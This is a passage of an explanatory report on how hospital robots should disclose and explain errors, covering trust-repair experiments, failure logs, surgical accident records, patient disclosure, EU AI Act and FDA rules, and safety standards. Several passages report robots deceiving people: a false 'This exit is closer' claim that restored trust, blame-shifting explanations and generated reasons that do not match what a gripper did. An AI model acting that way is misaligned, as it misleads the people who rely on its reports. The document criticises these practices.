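None of the four responses works well for long. *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) tested them with a robot co-worker that made repeated mistakes and gave one of the responses each time. The experiment had 240 participants (University of Michigan School of Information, *Robot*, 2023). After three mistakes, no response had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. Denials did worst throughout, while apologies, explanations and promises restored people's belief that the robot meant well, but not their belief in its ability or integrity.

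If a robot keeps making mistakes, a nurse may reasonably not want it to carry the tube, even while accepting that it is meant to help.

Esterwood and Robert later pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants, comparing each response with no repair. Apologies and explanations did best, but the overall effect was small. In *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025), Esterwood calls it too small to be practically meaningful. The effect may vary between people. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022), an experiment with 100 participants, found that people's attitudes to robots affected how well the responses worked. According to Wachowiak and colleagues' summary, explanations repaired trust better among people who already liked robots. Explanations may therefore be least effective at restoring the trust of frightened patients.

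Promises are risky because the robot may fail again. Nesset, Romeo and colleagues tested apologies with added warnings or promises in *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study of repeated failures. According to Tabatabaei and colleagues' summary, a robot that broke a promise lost more trust than one that hadn't responded to its error at all. A robot that has dropped a tube for unknown reasons therefore has no basis for promising that it won't drop another.

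Studies from 2025 also tested compensating for the damage, which the earlier experiments left out. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective repair after repeated violations, and *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that denial caused more discomfort than either an apology or compensation. If a robot drops a specimen, it could compensate by calling someone to take a new sample and marking it as urgent.

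The timing of a response also matters. When Robinette's simulated robot apologised or promised to do better straight after the detour, people were not significantly more likely to follow it later. When it did so during the fire alarm, as people were choosing an exit, they followed it about as often as the robot that had made no mistake. The difference between early and late was significant for the promise but not for the apology. The analysis left out the 29% of people who couldn't correctly identify the robot's message, so it may overstate how well a message works on distracted people. Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize*, again found that a delayed attempt to repair trust worked better than an early one.

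Robinette and colleagues conclude that a robot should wait to address its mistake until someone next has to decide whether to trust it. A hospital can't follow that advice literally when a robot drops a tube of blood, because the spill is an immediate hazard. The robot could report the drop at once and mention it again before its next delivery, when the nurse can choose to carry the next tube herself.

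A robot should acknowledge an error that is easy to see. In the puzzle experiment, participants trusted the robot more when it acknowledged a misplaced piece or a failed grip than when it carried on without comment. One participant who saw it misplace a piece said, "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong." A nurse who finds a tube in the wrong rack might likewise doubt her own memory. Acknowledging the 15-second freeze made no significant difference to trust, and several participants had assumed the robot was processing during the freeze.

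None of these experiments took place in a hospital, and the errors in them, such as a wrong box or a misplaced triangle, were harmless. Patients may be less forgiving when a robot's error means they need another needle stick.

### When repair restores trust that the robot does not deserve

Robinette's robot also persuaded people to follow it again by saying "This exit is closer." This was false, because the two exits were about equally far away, but nobody checked. The researchers counted this as successful trust repair because more people followed the robot, but those people had no better reason to follow it than before.

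Vague acknowledgements can have the same effect. In the puzzle experiment, the robot sometimes named its error and, after a failed grip or a misplaced piece, also fixed it. At other times it said only that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix anything that had. Trust didn't differ significantly between these versions. A manufacturer could therefore get much of the trust benefit of a working fault detector from one stock sentence, although a robot that can't tell what it did wrong deserves less trust than one that can.

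The cause a robot gives for its mistake also matters. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that explaining a violation as an error repaired every aspect of trustworthiness, while explaining it as a choice repaired only perceived ability. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation study in which blaming external factors was the most effective explanation. Both results give companies a reason to misdescribe failures. Suppose engineers had lowered a robot's grip force so that it could work faster. "The tube slipped" would be true, and would probably be better received than "my settings put speed ahead of grip", but it would hide the engineers' decision.

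Trying to restore trust is justified when people have lost more trust than the error warrants. If a nurse stops using a robot after one drop in 2,000 deliveries and people drop tubes more often, telling her both drop rates would help. Fixing the robot and then testing it provides evidence about its drop rate, which an apology does not. If the robot used to drop one tube in 100, it would need about 300 lifts in a row without a drop before staff could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen.

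*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes an explanation that promises too much. After a wrong delivery, the robot says that a smudge on its cameras caused the mistake and that a staff member has cleaned the lens, so the mistake won't happen again. But the lens could get smudged again. A better explanation would be "The lens is clean now, and I'll stop if it gets dirty again", provided the robot can detect the dirt.

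### Explaining a dropped specimen

A useful failure explanation covers what the robot attempted, what it observed, where the two diverged and what the person should do now. To produce one, the robot needs an expected result for every step of its plan. After a failure, a program goes through the log from the beginning and looks for the first step whose result fell outside the expected range. For the dropped tube, the log might contain this:

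| Time | Attempted | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | Grip the tube | Force of at least 2.0 newtons | 2.1 newtons |
| 14:02:09 | Lift the tube | Force stays above 1.5 newtons | Force falls to 1.1 newtons |
| 14:02:11 | Carry it to the tray | Gripper stays 13 mm open | Gripper closes completely |
| 14:02:14 | Release it | Camera sees the tube in the tray | Tray empty, tube on the floor |

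The divergence began at 14:02:09, when the tube started to slip. A program that read only the last line might report that the release had failed, and an engineer might waste time checking how the gripper opens. The first mismatch isn't always the cause, though. The tube may have been wet or the gripper pads worn, and an engineer couldn't tell which from this log.

The robot could then say, "Please keep away from the floor by the trolley. I dropped a blood tube there. It started to slip when I lifted it, and I don't know why. Someone with gloves needs to clear it up." The nurse's screen would also show that the tube came from bed nine, that the patient may need a new sample, and that the robot won't carry more tubes until someone has checked its gripper. The patient's details belong on the screen because visitors can hear the robot.

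Such explanations seem to help non-experts. In 2021 Devleena Das, Siddhartha Banerjee and Sonia Chernova tested several kinds on non-experts who saw a household robot fail to pick something up or put it down. People were best at identifying the problem and its solution when the explanation included both the context of the failure and the robot's previous actions. "I could not pick up the cup" is less useful than "I found the cup, but I could not pick it up because something is in front of it." Participants chose a solution but didn't carry it out, so the study can't show whether such explanations would help a nurse get a real robot working sooner.

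When the robot in Tabatabaei and colleagues' study ignored its error and gave no explanation, one participant was "very lost and unsure whether to help or not." When it asked for help, also without explaining the error, some participants were glad to be told what to do, while others thought it should have fixed the problem itself.

Software can now write these explanations for failures that engineers haven't anticipated. REFLECT, a 2023 system by Zeyi Liu, Arpit Bahety and Shuran Song, turns a robot's images, sounds and movements into a written summary. A language model checks whether each stage achieved its goal, explains the first one that didn't, and uses the explanation to plan a correction. As with other generated explanations, this one may not reflect what actually caused the failure.

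### What accident records show

In the largest study of harm involving surgical robots, Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) found 10,624 reports about robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013 in MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of device reports. The reports covered 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into the patient in 14.7% of the reports, and instruments operated in ways the surgeon hadn't intended in 8.6%. Surgical teams switched to another technique in 7.3%.

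From 2007 onwards, there were about 83 reports of injury or death for every 100,000 procedures, or roughly one in 1,200. This isn't the risk of harm from a robot, because patients also die from bleeding or infection after operations without robots, and a death report doesn't establish that the robot was the cause. Reports can also be incomplete, unverified or duplicated, and publicity or lawsuits can prompt a wave of them. The FDA warns against using the report database to calculate how often events occur.

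Other cases never reach the database. Michol Cooper, Martin Makary and colleagues compared it with news reports and court records up to 2012, and found eight robotic surgery cases that were handled improperly, including five for which nobody had filed a report. The figures are also old and mostly concern robots that copied a surgeon's movements. Less is known about hospital robots outside surgery. A delivery robot usually isn't a medical device, so if it knocks someone over, the only record may be in the hospital's own files.

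Even a complete report may leave out what matters for transparency. For example, "Instrument moved unexpectedly" could describe either a broken cable or a working robot in a mode the surgeon had misunderstood.

### The death of Stephen Pettitt

In February 2015 Stephen Pettitt, a 69-year-old retired music teacher, had a leaking heart valve repaired at the Freeman Hospital in Newcastle, England. The operation, the first of its kind in Britain to use a robot, went badly, and he died days later. At the inquest in 2018, the surgeon, Sukumaran Nair, accepted that he had not told Pettitt that being the first patient carried a higher risk. Nair had also missed training sessions on the robot.

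Two outside experts who had come to supervise left partway through the operation. The team had trouble communicating, partly because the sound from the surgeon's console was poor. The coroner found that Pettitt would probably have survived conventional surgery.

Most of the failures that emerged were human. Pettitt needed to know about his surgeon's experience before he agreed to the operation, and he could not have learned that from clearer displays on the robot. A database organised around device faults could easily miss such a case.

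### Telling the patient

Doctors often tell patients about harm without mentioning that an error caused it. In a study published in 2006 by Thomas Gallagher and colleagues, more than 2,600 American and Canadian doctors chose what they would tell patients after hypothetical errors. 56% chose words that mentioned the harm but not the error, and 42% would have said explicitly that an error had occurred. They were more willing to disclose errors that the patient could easily notice. Robots could make errors easier to conceal, because "the machine had a problem" sounds like bad luck even when someone skipped its maintenance.

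Some hospitals go further. The University of Michigan Health System began a programme in 2001 in which staff investigate, tell patients about errors, apologise and offer compensation when the care was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared the periods before and after its full introduction:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
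| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to settle a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Claims fell by 36% and lawsuits by 65%. The study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of the period, so the programme may not have caused the whole decline. In a later study of Massachusetts hospitals with similar programmes, claims improved at some and worsened at none. These findings give little support to the fear that honesty leads to many more lawsuits.

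An apology alone doesn't have the same effect. Many American states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi found in 2019 that these laws didn't reduce lawsuits, and that doctors who don't perform surgery became more likely to be sued. A doctor's apology may alert a patient to an error without giving her an explanation or compensation, and so may a robot's verbal apology.

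After a robot injures someone, a clinician should therefore lead the conversation. The robot can report the time, the force and the step that failed, but it can't take responsibility or decide on compensation. The woman whose specimen was dropped needs much less. A nurse could tell her, "The robot dropped your sample, so I'm afraid we need another. I'll take it myself if you'd prefer."

### A flight recorder for robots

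Clinicians can give an accurate account of a mistake only if the evidence is preserved. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on aircraft flight recorders. It would continuously record what the robot sensed, what it decided and what its motors did, with the time of each. The ultrasound arm's record would include the probe's position and force, the confidence of the arm's hand tracking, the rule that made it stop, what it said, its software version and any command from a person.

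A robot's records would be cheap to store. If it recorded 200 numbers 50 times a second, at 4 bytes each, it would fill about 3.5 gigabytes a day, and modest-quality video would add about 22 gigabytes. Investigators could use these records to check whether the robot's explanation matched what it had done, and whether a nurse pressed the stop button before or after the arm moved. They would still need interviews, because a recorder in Newcastle could have stored every movement of the instruments but not what the surgeon had told Pettitt beforehand.

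The strongest objection to having a recorder on a ward is privacy. It could capture patients undressing, private conversations, and visitors who never agreed to be recorded. Nurses might also worry that managers would use the recordings to time their breaks or blame them for the robot's errors. Staff who feel watched may stop using the robot or avoid reporting problems.

Designers could store positions and forces permanently but keep sound and video for only ten minutes unless the robot detects a collision, stops unexpectedly or someone presses a button. Hospitals could encrypt any recordings kept longer and let only an independent investigator open them. However, if the robot skips a joint without detecting the error and nobody notices in time, the video that could have shown why will be deleted.

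## What must be disclosed by law and under technical standards?

A hospital can largely decide how frank to be about a robot's mistakes, but the law requires the hospital and the robot's maker to disclose some things. Suppose a company sells the ultrasound arm to one hospital in Munich and another in Houston. In both cities, the company must satisfy a regulator or an approved assessor and give the hospital instructions and warnings. The woman with swollen knuckles is entitled to far less information, mostly under informed consent law, which long predates the robot.

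### The scanner as a European medical device

Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, a device that sends ultrasound into the body for diagnosis belongs at least to class IIa, the second lowest of four risk classes. Before selling the arm, the company must have it assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to check products.

The company's instructions must describe how the arm performs, what risks remain and when not to use it. Where relevant, they must also give staff the information they need to brief the patient about warnings and precautions. The regulation bans makers from misleading users or patients by failing to mention a likely risk. It leaves the briefing to staff, under national rules on consent.

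Makers of implants and of devices in the highest risk class generally have to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance, with a part for patients where relevant. Unlike the woman at the scanner, someone with a new hip can therefore read a summary of how well the implant performs.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts further duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU laws cover and an outside body must assess. The ultrasound arm meets this definition. So do the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, though some class I devices that manufacturers certify themselves may not.

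The Act's current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires the maker to give the "deployer", here the hospital, instructions that state how accurate the system is, what could reduce that accuracy and which foreseeable uses could endanger health. "When appropriate", the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people.

That last item could matter a great deal to the nurse. Suppose the arm gets a usable picture of 99% of ordinary joints but only 70% of badly deformed ones, and one joint in ten is badly deformed. Its overall rate is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 70% ≈ 96%. If she knew only that rate, she would have no reason to watch one patient more closely than another. With the separate figures, she would know to stand nearby when a patient's joints are badly deformed.

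Article 13 also requires the system to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A maker could arguably comply with a confidence score and a good manual, even if the arm never gave a reason for going back to the second knuckle.

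*Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the maker to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) summarises the hospital's own duties under Article 26. The hospital must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and support them, monitor how it runs, and, if a risk appears, suspend it and inform others.

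Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since people can know about it and still accept bad advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on the maker neglects causes in a system's design and in the setting where people use it. A nurse supervising three robots may understand overtrust and still have no time to look at the screen. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter warns against treating oversight as a cure-all, because the human's judgement may be poor too.

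None of these duties requires anyone to tell the patient anything. The Act does give people a right to know that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, and a right to an explanation of some decisions. But both rights apply only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and medical devices as such aren't on the list. If the hospital used software to rank applicants for a nursing job, a rejected applicant could ask what part it had played, but a patient whose scan the robot got wrong could not use the same right.

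### Which date applies to the scanner?

The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 don't apply to the arm until 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The recruitment software and other Annex III systems have to comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in products covered by Annex I, which includes medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The trade association MedTech Europe notes that the delay reflects one of its key recommendations.

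Many scanners will have longer than that. If the company lawfully sells one arm before the deadline, it can keep selling identical ones without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include robots in some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives makers a reason to keep their updates small. It also means a hospital can't assume that a newly made arm meets the new duties, because one bought in 2029 could still come without the instructions that Article 13 describes.

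The duties could also shrink before they take effect. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that makers don't have to do the same work twice. According to Taylor Wessing, a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

The Omnibus has already weakened hospitals' duty to ensure, as far as they can, that staff using AI understand it well enough. Hospitals must now take measures to support that understanding, and the European Parliament and Council added that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of it.

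### Telling the patient that it is an AI

Article 50 is the part of the AI Act that patients are most likely to encounter. The postponement didn't cover most of it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Since 2 August 2026, makers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

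A robot arm that talks to the patient and acts on her answers clearly interacts with her. A silent arm is harder to classify. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 count exchanges of physical actions as interaction but exclude systems that only collect data passively. A silent arm that adjusts when the patient moves her hand therefore probably counts as interacting with her.

The Commission accepts that visible mechanical parts, such as a steel arm, make it more obvious that a person is dealing with AI, but it wants the exception for obvious cases limited to those with almost no doubt. Makers can't rely on the exception if the likely audience includes vulnerable people to whom the AI would be less obvious, and hospital patients include people with dementia. A separate exemption covers diagnostic tools meant only for trained health professionals, which wouldn't fit an arm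 that converses with the patient.

The notice can be as short as "An AI system controls this arm." The Commission would not accept a tone on its own, a clause in the terms and conditions, or a vague word such as "assistant". One clear notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where the system deals with vulnerable people or gives health advice. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

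The Commission says the notice is meant to help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. It can't do much of that by itself, because the wording would be just as true of a robot arm that failed on one scan in 1,000 as of one that failed on every third scan. It can also leave the most important false belief uncorrected. The virtual doctor in the Munich experiment could announce that she was an AI and still appear to be holding the probe.

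If a robot uses emotion recognition, the hospital must tell patients and anyone else exposed to it that the system is in use, but doesn't have to say what it is for. The Act doesn't treat pain or tiredness as emotions, so the hospital would have to give notice of a camera that looked for signs of fear in a patient's face, but not of one that looked only for pain.

### Delivery robots and the Machinery Regulation

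In Europe, a robot that carries linen usually counts as machinery. The 2023 Machinery Regulation, which replaces the older machinery directive from 20 January 2027, comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a robot to explain its actions. Where relevant, makers of a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" that works with varying levels of autonomy must adapt it to communicate its planned actions, such as "what it is going to do and why", in a way that operators can understand.

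Operators are the people who install, run, adjust, clean, repair or move the machine. This includes a nurse who sends the robot to the laboratory, but not a visitor who encounters it. Lawyers may disagree about whether a neural network that stopped learning before the sale counts as "self-evolving".

The clause might also apply to the ultrasound arm. A medical device that is also machinery has to meet the machinery requirements where these are more specific than those in device law, and device law has no equally specific requirement about announcing planned actions. Even then, the required explanation would be for the nurse.

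The Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on instructions and oversight, but the Omnibus doesn't mention carrying over Article 50. Read literally, a machine whose AI counts as high-risk would then fall outside Article 50's duty to tell people that it is an AI. Yet the Commission's list of example systems covered by that duty includes humanoid robots and cobots, which work alongside people. The Commission published the list a week before the Omnibus took effect, and may have to explain how to reconcile the list with the Omnibus.

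### Clearance and disclosure in the United States

The company needs the FDA's permission to sell the arm to the hospital in Houston. Clearance, which ROPCA announced for Arthur, generally means that the maker has shown its device to be substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each cleared device online, but makers write it for regulators.

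Because the arm is a prescription device, its labelling has to give licensed practitioners the information they need to use it safely, including hazards and precautions. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI recommends that labelling say that the device uses AI and describe what the AI does, its inputs and outputs, how well it performed and on whose data, and its known limits. It also recommends plain-language information for patients or carers who operate a device themselves. FDA guidance, draft or final, consists of recommendations, so a company can satisfy the law in another way. In 2024 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles that include patients among the people who may need information.

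No general federal rule requires hospitals to tell patients that AI is involved in their care, although nearly three-quarters of Americans told Pew they want to know. Since January 2026, a Texas law has required providers to disclose their use of AI in a health service or treatment by the day that service or treatment begins, with more time in an emergency. California's narrower law covers clinical messages produced by generative AI. A spoken message needs a notice at the beginning and the end unless a licensed professional has reviewed it first, which is not possible when a robot answers questions live.

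For the ultrasound arm, the main duties come out like this:

| Who tells whom | Munich | Houston |
|---|---|---|
| Maker to assessor, before sale | Technical file to a notified body | Evidence of equivalence to the FDA |
| Maker to hospital | Device instructions now, AI Act details from August 2028 for new designs | Labelling now, with AI details that the FDA recommends |
| Maker to patient, through the robot | That she is dealing with an AI, unless obvious | Nothing under federal law |
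| Hospital to patient | What consent law requires, and any use of emotion recognition | What consent law requires, and that it uses AI |
| After a serious injury | Maker tells the authority within 15 days | Hospital tells the maker within 10 working days, and the maker tells the FDA within 30 days |

### Force limits in the ISO standards

Technical standards fill in details that laws leave open. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the EU, however, a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

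The scanner is a medical device, so the arm's maker would look first to the IEC 60601 family of standards for medical electrical equipment. The best-known robot safety standards, both from the International Organization for Standardization, exclude medical devices. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots such as mobile servants and wearable assistants. These two standards still show how engineers usually define safety near people.

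Technical standards define safety largely in physical terms. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates an earlier specification for shared workspaces that limits how hard a robot may press on each part of a person's body. For a trapped hand or finger, the limit is 140 newtons. The robot Cody wiped people's arms with an average force of 2.4 newtons, so a factory robot could squeeze a finger 58 times as hard, without saying anything, and stay within the limit. The limits are based on tests of when healthy adults begin to feel pain, so they are a poor guide for people with inflamed knuckles.

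The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 goes a little further by treating both a robot's wrong decisions and people's failure to notice the robot as hazards. A maker can deal with the failure to notice by adding a light or a sound, neither of which has to give a reason for what the robot does. ISO's revision widens the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general.

This emphasis makes sense because a force limit protects patients whether they are asleep or paying attention. An inspector can also check the limit with a gauge, but there is no equally simple way to check whether a patient understood.

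### IEEE 7001 and levels of transparency

IEEE 7001, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, is meant to let inspectors check how transparent a system is. A working group chaired by Alan Winfield wrote it for all kinds of autonomous systems. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. A robot with an event recorder could score well for investigators but badly for the person beside it.

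For users, the levels would look roughly like this on the ultrasound arm:

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that explains what the arm does in common situations |
| 2 | Interactive training, such as a simulated scan |
| 3 | An answer to "Why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if I moved my hand?" |
| 5 | A running explanation that adapts to the user |

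The standard doesn't tell a maker which level to reach, but a hospital could specify level 3 in a contract and then test for it. A higher level isn't always better, since a continuous explanation could make a patient miss the one message they need. The levels are also better at measuring whether a robot gives an explanation than whether the explanation is faithful. A robot arm whose language model made up a fluent answer every time might appear to meet level 3 until someone checked the answers against the arm's logs.

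Britain's Principles of Robotics, which experts drew up for the country's research councils in 2010, are simpler. Angelopoulos and colleagues quote the principle that robots shouldn't deceive vulnerable users and that "their machine nature should be transparent". It isn't law, but it covers some deception that Article 50 doesn't. For example, a robot that announced it was an AI and then pretended to be in pain would meet the notice requirement but arguably break the principle.

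### Humanoids and companions

Humanoids are hard to place in these categories because one machine might fetch linen in the morning and help a patient stand in the afternoon. Which law applies depends on the purpose its maker states. A two-legged robot may also fall over when its power is cut, which undermines the basic assumption in robot safety that cutting the power makes a machine safe. By 2025 an ISO group was drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. Hospitals will need a similar standard, and nurses will need instructions explaining what the robot does when they press stop.

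Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* that transparency for such machines has to cover decisions made in real time from sensor data. They add that it should also cover the state of the robot's hardware, a form of disclosure with no counterpart in purely digital AI. They also mention a Unitree H1 humanoid that lost control during testing in July 2025 and damaged equipment. A worn joint or a weak battery can make a robot dangerous even if its software is working perfectly, and people would not learn about either fault from a notice that the robot uses AI.

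Medical rules may not cover companion robots at all. A robot sold to ease loneliness is generally a consumer product, while one sold to treat agitation in dementia may be a medical device, even if the two are otherwise identical. The FDA has regulated the robotic seal Paro as a device since 2009. A similar toy sold without medical claims wouldn't need clearance, and its maker wouldn't have to show that it helps people.

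The duty to identify an AI matters more for companion robots. The European Commission gives a lifelike robotic pet as an example of an AI that people may not recognise as one, and expects reminders where people may become attached. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to state that they aren't human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. ElliQ's owners there include clients of the state's Office for the Aging. Neither rule requires the maker to disclose whether the robot would detect a fall.

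### Would stricter duties help?

One argument for stricter duties is that makers and hospitals will have information that patients lack. From 2028, makers of new designs will have to record when their robots fail and for whom, and give this information to hospitals. Summarizing the relevant parts on a page for patients would take little work by comparison. Patients can't bargain for this information themselves, and hospitals may be tempted to withhold it.

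Opponents can argue that people stop reading notices when they see too many. The Commission itself warns of this "banner blindness", and the American clinicians who received more reminders accepted fewer of them. A duty to explain every action could also lead to unreliable explanations. The cheapest way to comply would be a language model that always produces a reason, and DeepThinkVLA's written reasoning about its gripper often had little to do with what the gripper did. Small robotics companies also already have to satisfy both device law and the AI Act, and more paperwork would leave them less time for testing.

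These objections apply more to longer documents and compulsory explanations than to disclosure itself. A regulator could ask for evidence that people understand a few things, such as that a robot is holding the probe, which joints it often fails on and how to stop it. Makers already run tests like this with staff. The FDA recommends including at least 15 people from each group of users in a device's final usability test. About one in ten of the students in Cody's experiment misunderstood what the robot was doing. A test of 15 people would have a 79% chance of finding at least one case of a misunderstanding that common, but only a 26% chance if it affected 2% of patients. The test would therefore usually catch wording that confuses many patients, but would often miss rarer misunderstandings.

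Whether a company must include patients in such a test may depend on whether they count as users. A woman who only lays her hand on the table arguably doesn't operate the arm. If the company gives her a stop button, she does operate it, and the company then has to find out whether people like her can use the button.
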